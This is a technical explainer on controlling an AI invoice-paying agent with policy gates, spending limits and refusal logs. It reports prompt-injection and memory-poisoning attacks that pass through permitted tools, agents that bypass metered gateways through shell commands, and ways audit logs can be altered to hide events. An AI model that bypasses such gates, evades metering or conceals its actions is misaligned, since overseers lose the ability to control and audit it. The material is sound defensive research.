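- **Credential:** a valid signature from the issuer
- **Attestation:** a report that the program about to run the tool is the expected one

| Configuration | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests denied, of 555 |
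|---|---|---|
| Roles and restricted-data rule | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| The same, with tenant separation | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| Full policy and risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy and risk, with credential check | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy and risk, with attestation check | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| All checks | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

Most of the full policy's improvement came from separating tenants, which an ordinary access list can do without hindering legitimate work. Across ten sets of requests, the remaining policy and risk checks added an average of 2.3 percentage points over the access list alone.

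The credential and attestation checks blocked the same eight attacks because the generator had paired every bad credential with a tampered program. When Ali and colleagues separated the two faults, 92 attacks across the ten sets got past the policy. The credential check caught 61 of them, attestation caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

The experiment provides no evidence about isolation, meaning the containment of a compromised agent, because the isolation step was a simulated stand-in that ran in the same process and created no barrier. The same team designed both the attacks and the rules, and no live model took part. The percentages therefore describe only this set of requests and do not show how much protection a company should expect.

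The rules blocked every attempt to use a tool outside the requester's role, but 46.6% of prompt injections and 57.9% of memory-poisoning attacks still got through with all the checks on. Every attack that got through used a permitted tool with permitted data, within its own tenant.

### Permitted actions that serve the wrong purpose

The invoice agent has the same weakness, as the forged €480 invoice showed. A genuine supplier could also bill €430 for goods it never delivered, and `pay-invoice` would allow the payment if the order was approved.

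Researchers have tried several ways to catch such actions, and each also blocks some legitimate work.

| Measure | Attacks it stopped | Legitimate work it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of known payees (*aiAuthZ*) | All 7 attacker-directed calls | A first payment to a new payee |
| Checks on destination and intent (Ali and colleagues) | 523 of 588 attacker goals | Steps in 6 of 97 tasks |
| Risk threshold lowered from 75 to 60 (Ali and colleagues) | 92 more of 1,093 attacks | 77 more of 555 requests |

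The first two results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Kodathala used its banking tasks with two models, both of which resisted the attacks even without a defense. When there was no attack, the payee list lowered the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%. One blocked payment accounts for the whole drop, so the percentages are based on very few tasks.

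Ali and colleagues required an action's destination to appear in the user's request or the organization's directory. Risky actions, such as deleting something, also needed a matching word in the request. They tested these checks by replaying the benchmark's reference calls instead of running a model. The checks stopped 99.3% of attacker goals in banking but only 65.8% in travel, where the harm was often in the content, such as a hotel review the attacker wanted posted. Five of the six affected tasks involved inviting a new person whose address the agent had found on a web page.

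The risk score shows why a general measure of suspicion is expensive:

risk = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − trust)

Each risk runs from 0 to 100, and trust from 0 to 1. A request with the maximum prompt risk and no other warning sign scores only 35, below the threshold of 75. Ali and colleagues calculate that lowering the threshold to 60 wrongly denies about 0.84 more requests for each extra attack it blocks.

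That trade-off depends on the data, in which attacks outnumber legitimate requests two to one. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would mean about 1,650 wrongful denials for each extra attack blocked. At 252 payments a month, lowering the threshold would leave finance staff with about 47 wrongly denied payments to handle instead of 12. A lower threshold is hard to justify for routine invoices, though it may make sense for rare and dangerous actions.

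A better approach for the invoice agent is to turn the purpose into a fact that the engine can check, such as a delivery record from the warehouse. Requiring this record before payment would stop the bill for undelivered goods, but it would also block deposits and invoices for services, which have no delivery record. The company could send those to the finance staff or write a separate rule for them.

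An engine that evaluates each request separately also cannot detect harm that arises only from several requests together, such as when the agent makes a permitted lookup of a supplier's bank details and then posts them to the chat channel. Ali and colleagues point to systems such as CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and checks that origin at each tool call, and to tools that examine a whole plan before it starts. They did not test either approach.

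An attacker can also exploit exceptions. After a denial, an agent under the attacker's influence could read the reason, "payee not on file", and ask someone to add the attacker's account. A change to the supplier file therefore needs approval from a person who confirms it with the supplier, using contact details the company already had.

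## Limiting spending, calls and computing time

The policy engine can refuse a payment that would take the day's total above €5,000, but only if it receives the correct total. Keeping that total correct is difficult because several copies of the agent may pay at the same moment and the bank's replies can get lost. Limits on model use and tool calls have the same problems.

### Kinds of limit

The table adds some invented limits to the invoice agent's two spending limits.

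| Kind | Example | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | €500 for one payment | Payment service |
| Per period | €5,000 a day | Payment service |
| Per period | 20 purchase-order lookups a minute | Tool gateway |
| Total | €0.20 of model use for one invoice | Model gateway |
| Concurrent | Four copies of the agent, using 8 GB of memory together | Operating system |

Each limit needs an enforcement point that can refuse the use before it happens. The tool gateway does this for tool calls. A model gateway does it for requests to the model provider, and also counts model tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. The operating system can stop a program that uses too much memory or processor time, but it has no access to the amount of a payment.

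An alert is weaker than a limit because it doesn't stop payments. If the finance staff get a message when spending reaches €4,000 of a €5,000 budget, they may be able to find out why, but the agent can spend the remaining €1,000 before anyone reads it. The alert is a useful early warning if something else refuses any payment that would take the total above €5,000.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it counts money or payments. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a finance agent with four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payout but expects to correct at most one. Suppose the correction concerns the 12-unit payout, and the payment service cannot verify this before the payouts are due. A cap on the total amount sent to alternative recipients must then be at least 12, or it would block the genuine correction.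 Under that cap, a compromised agent could misdirect all 24 units by sending 12 to the outdated recipient and the three 4-unit payouts to the wrong alternatives. A cap of one payment to an alternative recipient lowers the worst case to 16, because only one of the 4-unit payouts could be misdirected. In larger test batches, the count cap reduced the worst case by about 3% to 17%, depending on the payments.

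### Four payments at once

Whether a spending limit allows a request depends on what has happened since the last one, while an access rule can give the same answer every time. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two sub-agents with the same narrow permission can both try to spend the last dollar in the budget.

Suppose the company runs four copies of the invoice agent under one daily limit. Together they have spent €4,700, and each now asks to pay €250. The enforcement point looks up the total for all four requests before it records any of the payments, so each request passes:

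€4,700 + €250 = €4,950

The bank then makes all four payments, bringing the day's total to €5,700. The policy engine's decisions were correct, since `paidToday` was €4,700 in every request.

The remedy is to check the total and reserve the money in one atomic step, which means that no other request can come in between. A database can do this with a single conditional update (amounts in cents):

```sql
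UPDATE daily_budget
SET reserved = reserved + 25000
WHERE day = '2026-03-26'
  AND spent + reserved + 25000 <= 500000;
```

If the update changes a row, the enforcement point has reserved €250 and can send the payment. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

| Request | Spent or reserved before | Total if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €4,700 | €4,950 | Reserved |
| Second | €4,950 | €5,200 | Refused |
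| Third | €4,950 | €5,200 | Refused |
| Fourth | €4,950 | €5,200 | Refused |

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this race with three sub-agents that shared a model budget of 60 units and made calls costing 23 units each. Code that checked the budget before the call and recorded the cost afterward spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, the code never overspent. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the race causes overspending but not how often this happens in practice.

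The locked version also refused a call unnecessarily. It reserved 31 units per call to be safe, so only one call fit under the limit of 60, although two would have used only 46. Once the first call had finished and returned its unused 8 units, there was room for a second. A refused agent should therefore be able to ask again after other reservations have settled.

### Settling and releasing a reservation

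If the bank confirms the €250 payment, the enforcement point settles the reservation by moving the amount from "reserved" to "spent". If the bank rejects the payment, the enforcement point releases the amount for other payments. A model call usually costs less than the amount reserved for it, so the gateway settles the actual cost and releases the rest.

The hard case is a payment with no reply, because the bank may have received the instruction and be slow to answer. Suppose the enforcement point releases the €250 after a minute and another copy of the agent spends it. If the first payment then goes through, the total is €5,200. Zhu and Wang point out that waiting longer does not help, because at any deadline a payment that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late.

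They therefore keep the money reserved until the receiving service either confirms the payment or proves that it did not happen and no longer can. If the service can do neither, the system writes the amount off permanently. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, similarly charges an unclear outcome at the reserved maximum when it has no better measurement. The invoice agent might lose the use of €250 for the rest of the day, but this small loss keeps it within its limit.

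A reservation can safely expire if the enforcement point never sent the payment. The enforcement point needs to write a lasting record before it contacts the bank, so that it can check this after a crash. *AID-Guard* (2026) writes this record first, and after a restart it either looks up the outcome or repeats exactly the same request.

Retries need the same care, because both copies of a duplicate payment may fit within the daily limit. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the server issues a new single-use token for the second request, the agent can send another $500, even though it uses each token only once. In the paper's 10,152 test runs with three families of models, uncertain outcomes often led agents to repeat a call.

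The CapLease system ties the permission to the user's approval and gives each approved payment an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries. A bank that supports such keys returns the first result instead of paying again. If the bank ignores the key, CapLease can still limit how many payments it approves, but it cannot guarantee that the bank makes each payment only once.

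The invoice agent's key should be based on the supplier and invoice number. If it were based on the supplier and amount, two genuine €250 invoices from the same supplier would count as one payment.

A payment reserved at 11:59 p.m. may reach the bank after midnight, and under the company's claim, a payment counts toward the day the bank accepts it. Until the bank reports when it accepted the payment, the enforcement point should count it against both days' limits.

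### Limiting the rate of calls

A common way to limit the rate of calls is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each call removes one token, and the gateway refuses calls when the bucket is empty. These tokens are counters, unrelated to access tokens or model tokens.

Suppose the bucket for purchase-order lookups holds 20 tokens and gains one every three seconds. If the agent sends 30 lookups at once, 20 succeed and the gateway refuses 10. After 15 seconds the bucket has gained five tokens, so five of the refused lookups can succeed. The most calls the agent can make in a period is:

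capacity + refill rate × time

For one minute, that is 20 + 20 = 40 calls, twice what someone might expect from "20 a minute". To allow no more than 20 in any minute, the gateway would have to record the times of recent calls or use a smaller bucket and a slower refill.

A token bucket would be a poor way to enforce the €5,000 daily limit. A bucket that held €5,000 and refilled at €5,000 a day would let the agent spend almost €10,000 in its first 24 hours.

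If a gateway runs as several processes, they need to share their counters. Four processes with separate counters would allow four times as many calls, so *aiAuthZ* requires a single shared store.

### Dividing a budget

The company could give each copy of the agent its own share of the daily limit. The shares must add up to no more than the whole:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

A parent agent handing out €5,000 to four copies could give each one €1,250. The parent must then give up that €5,000, or it could spend the same money again. Each copy can check its own share without contacting the others, so it can keep working if the network fails.

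The drawback of separate shares is that money can go unused. A copy that has spent €1,100 of its share must refuse a €250 invoice even if the other three have spent nothing. Sharing one total avoids this, but then every payment needs a connection to the shared record, so no copy can pay during a network failure. Zhu and Wang prove that agents that cannot communicate risk an overrun if they are all free to spend the same remaining unit. For 12 payments a day, I expect the shared total to be the better choice, since an invoice can wait until the connection returns.

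Returning apparently unspent money to the parent can again let workers exceed the total limit. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator is allowed two paid calls and gives one to each of two workers. One worker uses its call. The other sends a request but gets no reply, so the coordinator gives that call to the first worker, which uses it. When the delayed request completes, the workers have made three paid calls. Checking that the shares add up would not catch this, because they did at every step. The coordinator also needs to track requests whose outcome is unknown.

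*Agent libOS* instead counts each use against the limits of the sub-agent and every agent above it. A parent can then give its sub-agents limits that add up to more than its own, because its own limit still caps their combined use.

### Reconciling the ledger

A ledger of reservations lets an auditor check whether the enforcement point kept the total correctly, because the money available, reserved and spent must always add up to the daily limit. Zhu and Wang's version of this equation also has separate entries for money in transit between agents, payments with unknown outcomes and amounts written off.

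Here is a constructed ledger for a quiet day:

| Time | Entry | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Opening balance | €5,000 | €0 | €0 |
| 09:10 | Reserve €430 for payment A | €4,570 | €430 | €0 |
| 09:11 | Settle A | €4,570 | €0 | €430 |
| 10:20 | Reserve €480 for payment B | €4,090 | €480 | €430 |
| 10:25 | Release B | €4,570 | €0 | €430 |
| 11:40 | Reserve €250 for payment C | €4,320 | €250 | €430 |
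| 11:41 | Settle C | €4,320 | €0 | €680 |
| 24:00 | Closing balance | €4,320 | €0 | €680 |

Every row adds up to €5,000. The closing balance also follows from the entries:

€5,000 opening − €1,160 reserved + €480 released = €4,320

The bank's record, however, shows payments of €1,160, €480 more than the ledger. Matching the payments one by one shows that the difference is payment B. The enforcement point released the money reserved for B at 10:25, probably because it had received no reply, but the bank made the payment.

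The agent stayed within its limit that day, but the enforcement point was faulty because it would have allowed another €4,320 in payments when only €3,840 was left. On a busier day, the total could have reached €5,480.

For model use, the company can compare the gateway's ledger with the provider's bill. Khan warns that a provider may leave out the final usage figure when someone cancels a response partway through. A gateway that records the missing figure as zero will show a lower total than the bill.

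### Measured overruns and the cost of preventing them

Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets, reported between 2023 and April 2026 on the public issue trackers of agent software. The largest loss was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost $235 in four days to a loop. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the cases show that overruns recur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

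He then ran an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of $0.02. Five existing setups overspent in all 30 runs, while his own library, which reserves the estimated cost before each call, never did. The existing setups failed for two reasons:

- **Counting the wrong thing.** Some limited the number of turns, which does not limit their cost. In a related test with a smaller budget, one spent 1,395% of it.
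- **Delayed metering.** Others tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call, so they allowed one call too many.

One extra call is a large overrun on such a small budget. It would matter much less on a budget of $50, unless many agents made their extra call at once. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates also kept a single agent within budget, so the protection comes from reserving the estimated cost before the call, and a company can do that without Khan's library.

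*Agent Contracts* (2026) gives another example of late detection. In 50 trials with three cooperating agents, the agents' shares of the budget never added up to more than the total. One agent still used 56,000 model tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the system stopped it.

Reserving money in advance requires estimating the highest possible cost, and cautious estimates set aside more money than is needed. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Counting the input exactly with the provider's tokenizer lowered this to about 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. In a live test with a $0.05 budget, his library completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused.

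Estimates can also be too low. Khan notes that providers bill for hidden reasoning, which the usual cap on output length may not cover. For reasoning models, he recommends relying mainly on the provider's own reasoning limits.

### Limits in a signed payment mandate

So far, the company has kept its limits in its own systems. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, puts them in a signed document called a mandate, so that outside payment companies can check them too. The user signs an *open* mandate that sets conditions, and the agent later signs a *closed* mandate for a specific payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the service that supplies the payment credential to check the closed mandate against every condition, using ordinary code instead of a language model.

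The conditions for the invoice agent might look like this:

```json
[
  {"type": "payment.amount_range",
   "currency": "EUR", "max": 50000},
  {"type": "payment.budget",
   "currency": "EUR", "max": 5000.00},
  {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
   "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 20}
]
```

They allow up to 20 payments of at most €500 each and €5,000 in total. The budget covers the whole life of the mandate and does not reset daily, so the company would have to sign a new mandate each day. Setting the frequency to `DAILY` would not help, because that requires payments to be about a day apart.

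AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, and the budget example, 1000.00, looks like dollars rather than cents. If the company wrote its budget as 500000 cents and the verifier read the number as euros, the limit would be €500,000 instead of €5,000.

A signature prevents anyone from changing the limit, but the verifier still has to keep the running total. AP2 requires the verifier to add each approved amount to that total. Simultaneous requests would cause the same race as before unless the verifier reserves the money atomically. The protocol also directs the agent's software not to submit overlapping payments, but a compromised agent could ignore this, and payment services may reject overlaps but don't have to. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, a vendor's documentation,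 describes a gate that records the budget and recurrence conditions but does not yet enforce them.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. They showed that an attacker who manipulates what the agent reads before signing can obtain a valid mandate for something the user did not want. AP2 is also designed for shopping, where the merchant signs the checkout, and bank transfers are still on its roadmap. For now, a limit at the bank would work better for the invoice agent.

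### Unmetered tools and half-finished tasks

A gateway's spending limit covers only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run shell commands could bypass the gateways, as the agents in the *aiAuthZ* tests did, and call a paid search service without either gateway counting the cost. The company would learn of the extra use from the service's bill, but only after it owed the money.

Limits can also be too tight to allow any work. Khan divided 60 units among three sub-agents. Each received 20 but had to reserve 31 to make a call, so none could make one. With 100 units, each received 33, and all three finished after spending 69 in total.

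A limit that stops a task halfway can do more harm than one that prevents it from starting. For example, the invoice agent might run out of model budget after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid. On its next run, the agent would find the invoice still marked unpaid and try to pay it again. An idempotency key based on the invoice number would prevent a second payment, but the finance staff would still have inaccurate records.

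The company can reduce this risk by reserving, before the agent starts, enough model budget for the whole invoice, including the final steps. If a typical invoice costs €0.04 to process and the most expensive one so far cost €0.15, a limit of €0.20 per invoice leaves room for difficult cases and still stops a runaway loop. When the day's model budget runs low, the gateway should refuse new invoices first and let the agent finish those it has started.

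## Recording refusals

When the invoice agent pays €430, the bank and the supplier each have a record of the payment. When the gate refuses a €740 invoice, no money moves and neither learns of the request, so only the gate can record the refusal.

Most audit software writes an entry when an action happens, so it writes nothing when the gate stops one. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes recording the gate's decision instead, because the gate makes one whether or not an action follows. B adds that denials are the records people need most often and keep least often, but gives no figures. The log in *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, contains only authorization decisions, each with the inputs needed to re-evaluate it.

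### What a denial record needs

Here is a constructed record for the €740 invoice, with the amount in cents:

```json
{
  "request_id": "0312-044",
  "time": "2026-03-12T10:02:17+01:00",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "action": "PayInvoice",
  "arguments": {"invoice": "F-2207", "supplier": 214,
                "amount": 74000, "payeeAccount": "acct-8842"},
  "decider": "payment-gate",
  "policy_version": 3,
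  "decision": "deny",
  "rule": "pay-invoice",
  "reason": "amount_above_limit",
  "denied_by": "gate",
  "enforced": true,
  "sent_to_bank": false
}
```

It also needs the context that lets an auditor recompute the decision, such as the day's total.

The gate should record the arguments as it received them. *CATP* (2026), an authorization and audit system for agents, warns that software that translates requests into a standard form can turn two different sets of arguments into the same recorded action. An auditor then could not tell which request the gate had refused.

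Cedar doesn't identify a rule when it denies the €740 payment, so to record the reason, the gate has to test the conditions of `pay-invoice` one at a time to find the one that failed. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) makes the reason optional. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) builds on that format and requires a reason for every denial and every rate limit. The agent can get a shorter answer, such as "send this to the finance staff", so that an attacker steering it learns less about the rules.

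Some formats record hashes instead of contents. *Cedulon Decision Profile* (Dogru, 2026) stores hashes of the request, the policy and any other inputs. A company can show such a record to outsiders without revealing its suppliers, but it must keep the original requests for its auditor. However, short messages are easy to guess from their hashes. An outsider who knew everything about the request except the amount could hash all one million amounts up to €10,000 and find the match.

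### Whether anything ran afterward

In the last two fields of the record, the gate reports what happened after its decision. B distinguishes a gate that enforces its decisions from one that only advises. If the agent's software can ignore a "deny", the record doesn't show that the payment was stopped. Denials in the *aiAuthZ* gateway's default mode, for example, would need `"enforced": false`.

Dogru checks refusals against a list of what happened, which should come from a party independent of the gate. Every allowed action must match exactly one effect, and every refusal must match none. If a payment appears under a reference that the gate refused, the audit fails with the finding "effect-against-refusal". Not all software makes this check. In September 2026, a reader of the draft gave another format's verifier one record refusing an action and another reporting that the action ran, and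 the verifier accepted both without a warning.

The reference has to identify the agent's request, because the invoice number alone would cause false alarms. The finance staff may well pay the €740 invoice themselves that afternoon. That payment carries the same invoice number, but it does not mean the agent got around the gate.

### One attempt, one outcome

A gate could still record only the refusals that make it look good. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a rule that makes some omissions visible. Kamimura wrote the draft for systems that generate text and images. He cites a January 2026 incident in which, by his account, the Grok model produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders could not check whether the model had refused anything.

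The rule works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, the system records an attempt, with a unique identifier, the time and a hash of the prompt.
2. Only then does it evaluate whether the request is safe.
3. It records exactly one outcome, which cites the attempt's identifier. The outcome is DENY, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke.

If a system logs each attempt before evaluating it, a missing outcome is noticeable. A system that evaluated first could leave out the requests it handled badly. Kamimura's August 2026 revision made the stronger claim that logging first "prevents" selective logging. The October revision withdrew that word because a system can still omit the attempt itself. That revision also reports no known implementations by outsiders.

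The rule needs some changes for tool calls. The invoice agent's gate would record the tool and its arguments as the attempt, before it contacts the policy engine. DENY and ERROR carry over, but GENERATE combines two events that are separate for a payment, since the gate may allow a payment that the bank then rejects. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker for coding agents that writes one record authorizing the operation before it runs and another giving the result afterward. The invoice agent's gate should likewise record "allow" as the outcome of the attempt and put the bank's answer in a later record.

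Requests that wait for a person also differ because they have no outcome until the person answers. For example, policy might let the manager approve a €740 payment. If she doesn't answer by the approval deadline, the gate should record a denial. An attempt that is still open after that points to a fault.

#### Counting the records

Suppose the gate records 1,000 attempts of all kinds in a month, including lookups and messages. The outcomes should add up to the same number:

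930 allowed + 62 denied + 8 errors = 1,000

Someone who wants to hide an attack on the gate could change the log in several ways.

| Change to the log | Attempts | Outcomes | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one denial | 1,000 | 999 | One attempt has no outcome |
| Delete one denial and copy another | 1,000 | 1,000 | The totals agree, but one attempt has no outcome and another has two |
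| Relabel one denial as an error | 1,000 | 930 + 61 + 9 = 1,000 | Nothing |
| Delete one denial and its attempt | 999 | 930 + 61 + 8 = 999 | Nothing |

An auditor therefore needs to match identifiers, not just compare totals, and even matching them misses the last two changes. Kamimura acknowledges that a log still satisfies the rule after an attempt and its outcome are deleted together. Detecting such a deletion requires someone else to hold evidence of what the log contained, such as a transparency service's log or the signed totals of allowed, denied and deferred requests in Dogru's draft.

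The rule also has no effect on requests that never enter the log. In one case Zhao constructed, a signed log containing three emails passes verification, although the gateway recorded four.

### No answer without a record

Gates can also lose records by accident. Suppose a gate allows a payment and lets the agent proceed before writing the record. If the gate crashes before the record is written, the payment goes through with no record of the decision.

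Under fail-closed recording, the gate gives no decision until it has safely stored the record. *CATP* and *Names Are Not Objects* both write the record before they permit an action, and in the latter a failed write stops the operation. The record must also be durable, meaning it survives a crash. Databases and operating systems can report that a record is saved when it is still only in memory. *Names Are Not Objects* can force each record to disk, but its performance tests ran with that option off.

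A system can fail closed on its decisions without reliably recording them. The system in Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call* (2026) denies a request if the policy is unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired. According to Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the same system writes its audit record only after it has returned the decision, so a crash between the two steps could leave a correct decision unrecorded.

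#### Thirteen kinds of failure

Shaw tested whether fail-closed recording keeps a log complete when parts of the system fail, using Oathpost, his own decision service for agents. Oathpost saves each decision in a PostgreSQL database before it answers, and returns an error if the save fails. It also depends on a policy engine and a cache that holds counters.

He injected 13 kinds of fault:

- He stopped, killed and froze the database.
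- He cut the network to the database, in one version restoring the connections afterward and in another resetting them.
- He delayed traffic to and from the database by 50 milliseconds each way, and then by 250.
- He filled the storage that holds the records.
- He killed the decision service itself, three times in each run.
- He killed and froze both the policy engine and the cache.

Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second. Except in the runs that killed the decision service, the fault lasted from second 20 to second 40. There were five runs for each fault and five without a fault. A separate program recorded every answer and compared its list with the database afterward.

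The 70 runs produced 155,946 requests. The service gave a decision on 125,112 of them, returned an error for 29,166 and left 1,668 unanswered. Every decision that reached a client had exactly one record, and every record matched a request.

To show that his checker could detect a loss, Shaw then let the database confirm each record before writing it to disk, and killed the database in five more runs. The database lost its records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run. The remaining records still passed their integrity check because only the newest entries were missing and the earlier ones were unchanged.

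Zero missing decisions is a good result, but five trials of each fault are too few to establish how rare a loss would be. Losses can occur only in the fraction of a second around a failure, so Shaw rejects treating the 125,112 decisions as independent trials, which would suggest a loss rate below about 1 in 42,000. He ran everything on one laptop and did not test a power cut or a malicious administrator.

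#### Lost availability and delay

Fail-closed recording stops work whenever the gate can't write a record. The table shows the share of requests that received no decision under some of the faults. Except for the repeated killings, the faults were active for 27% of each run.

| Fault | Requests with no decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Database killed | 25.2% |
| Database traffic delayed by 50 ms each way | 22.7% |
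| Record storage full | 16.5% |
| Decision service killed three times | 14.2% |
| Cache killed | 14.8% |

A slow database did almost as much harm as a failed one. With the 50-millisecond delay, the service delivered about one decision a second while receiving 30 requests a second. Saving a record takes several exchanges with the database, and each customer's records are saved one at a time. Service usually returned within a second of the repair, and within five seconds at worst.

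When nothing was broken, the overhead was small. At 20 requests a second, half of the answers arrived within 28 milliseconds, and saving the record took about 45% of the service's processing time. One customer could typically make 58.5 requests a second before more than 1% of answers took longer than half a second. This limit could matter to a company with thousands of busy agents, but the invoice agent sends about 1,000 requests a month.

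Waiting for the disk caused little of the delay. The setting that lost seven decisions cut the average time to save a record by 2.4 milliseconds, from 12.9 to 10.5. For payments, that saving does not justify losing evidence.

#### What the log leaves out during an outage

The log in these tests was complete only for decisions that clients received. Only one of the 29,166 requests that got an error had a decision record. Under fail-closed settings, an outage therefore stops many requests without adding denials to the log. Recording attempts first would not help if the database that stores them is down. The company has to find those requests in the harness's log, and the gate should at least mark the period when it could not write. The profile by Gomes Marques includes a marker for periods when the signing service is unavailable.

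Some records described permissions that nobody used in time. A further 287 requests got no answer despite a recorded decision, and 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's client software would have timed out. An "allow" in the log therefore does not show that the payment was made. In the monthly example, some of the 930 allowed requests may have had no effect.

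The tests also did not cover an enforced denial. Half of the requests broke a rule, but they came from an agent role in "observe" mode, in which Oathpost records DENY but lets the call run. The DENY records for these calls therefore should not be counted as blocked actions. The same code saves both kinds of record, so records of enforced denials would probably survive the same faults, but Shaw lists the missing test as a gap.

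Oathpost's default settings are also looser than the paper's title suggests. Unless the company sets a role to fail closed, the client software lets the call run when it gets no decision, and records the missing decision in a local file. With roles set to fail closed, Shaw found no call that ran without a recorded "allow" in 20 runs, which included crashes of the database, the decision service and the cache.

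Fail-closed recording can't ensure that denials are recorded. If a gate holds back an "allow" until the record is safe, a recording failure stops the payment, but holding back a "deny" doesn't affect the payment, which wouldn't happen either way. A gate could therefore lose all its denial records and still protect the money, and the loss could go unnoticed for months unless somebody checks that each attempt has a recorded outcome.

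### Logging after the answer

Many systems answer a request before logging it because this is faster and lets work continue if the log fails. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that such a system must disclose that it answers before durable evidence exists. Shaw reports that Beshane's prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it kept records in a buffer and about 242 when it forced each record to disk.

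Records in a buffer are easy to lose. Open Policy Agent holds its decision log in memory between uploads and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. Shaw also describes a language model gateway whose developers found that their first background logging queue had silently lost data in production. He did not test a system that answers before saving the record against his 13 faults, so there is no direct comparison of how many records it would lose and how many a system that saves first would lose.

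The company can choose differently for each tool. A payment with no record is worse than a payment that arrives an hour late, so the payment tool should fail closed. Reading the supplier mailbox could continue during an outage if the gate records the gap. Shaw describes a system, Tracekit, that already lets users set this for each class of tool.

### Reading refusal counts

The 62 denials in the monthly example might suggest that the gate stopped 62 attacks. Suppose the finance staff review them and find the following:

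| Reason | Denials | Separate requests | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount above €500 | 33 | 18 | Genuine invoices, some of which the agent submitted repeatedly |
| Account not on file | 16 | 7 | Five suppliers had changed banks, and two invoices were forged |
| Order not approved | 9 | 9 | Employees had not yet approved the orders |
| Action not permitted | 4 | 1 | The agent tried to change a purchase order |

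Retries account for 27 of the denials, and only two of the 35 separate requests were attacks. The gate correctly refused the forged invoices. The repeated requests suggest that the agent's instructions don't explain what to do after a refusal. The attempt to change a purchase order needs investigation, because either the model made a mistake or something it read misled it. If most of the 18 large invoices were for €510 or €520, the company may also have set its limit too low.

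A falling refusal count is just as ambiguous. The agent may have improved, somebody may have loosened the rules, or some requests may have bypassed the gate. Monthly counts are comparable only if the policy version stayed the same.

#### Choosing the denominator

The 62 denials are 6.2% of the 1,000 attempts. If 300 of those attempts were payments, the denial rate for payments is 58 out of 300, or 19.3%. Both figures are correct, so a report has to specify which requests were counted. Dogru requires every published count to be labeled with the gate, channel and period it covers.

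Neither percentage measures how well the gate stops forged invoices, because that would require the total number of forgeries, including any among the allowed payments. The gate may have stopped two out of two or two out of ten. The company would have to examine a sample of allowed payments to find out.

A bounded refusal is easier to verify because it covers only a defined class of requests, under a named policy version, over a stated period. For example: *from 1 to 31 March 2026, the gate refused every payment request above €500 that reached it, under version 3 of the payment policy.* An auditor can look up each attempt above €500 and check that it was denied and that no payment followed. The number of attempts should appear next to the result. If there were 33, the claim describes what the gate did, but if there were none, it doesn't show that the gate works, and the company would need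 a deliberate test, such as the probes in an IETF draft on refusal transparency.

### Wrongly refused requests

A refusal can be wrong because the gate misapplies the policy, the policy blocks work the company wants done, or the facts are out of date. Suppose the finance staff had already confirmed the new accounts of the five suppliers that changed banks, but nobody had updated the supplier file. The log would contain the old account numbers, so an auditor who repeated the decision would get the same "deny". Kamimura similarly notes that a logged refusal shows that a system claimed to refuse something, and when, but not that the refusal was correct.

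A refusal can be correct even if the invoice is later paid. The finance staff may have paid all 18 refused invoices above €500, but the refusals were still correct because the policy was meant to send those invoices to a person.

Those five refusals give two error rates. The denials covered 34 separate payment requests, so 5 of 34, or 14.7%, were wrongly refused. If the gate rightly allowed 240 payments, it should have allowed 245, and it wrongly refused 5 of those, or 2.0%. The first rate indicates how much of the finance staff's review time goes to the gate's mistakes, and the second how often the gate blocks a payment it should allow.

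### Model refusals in the log

A harness may also log the times the model itself declined to act. If the agent reads a suspicious invoice and replies that it won't pay, no request reaches the gate. The log entry shows that the model declined on that occasion, but not that anything would have stopped the payment if the model had agreed, since a system with no gate could produce the same entry.

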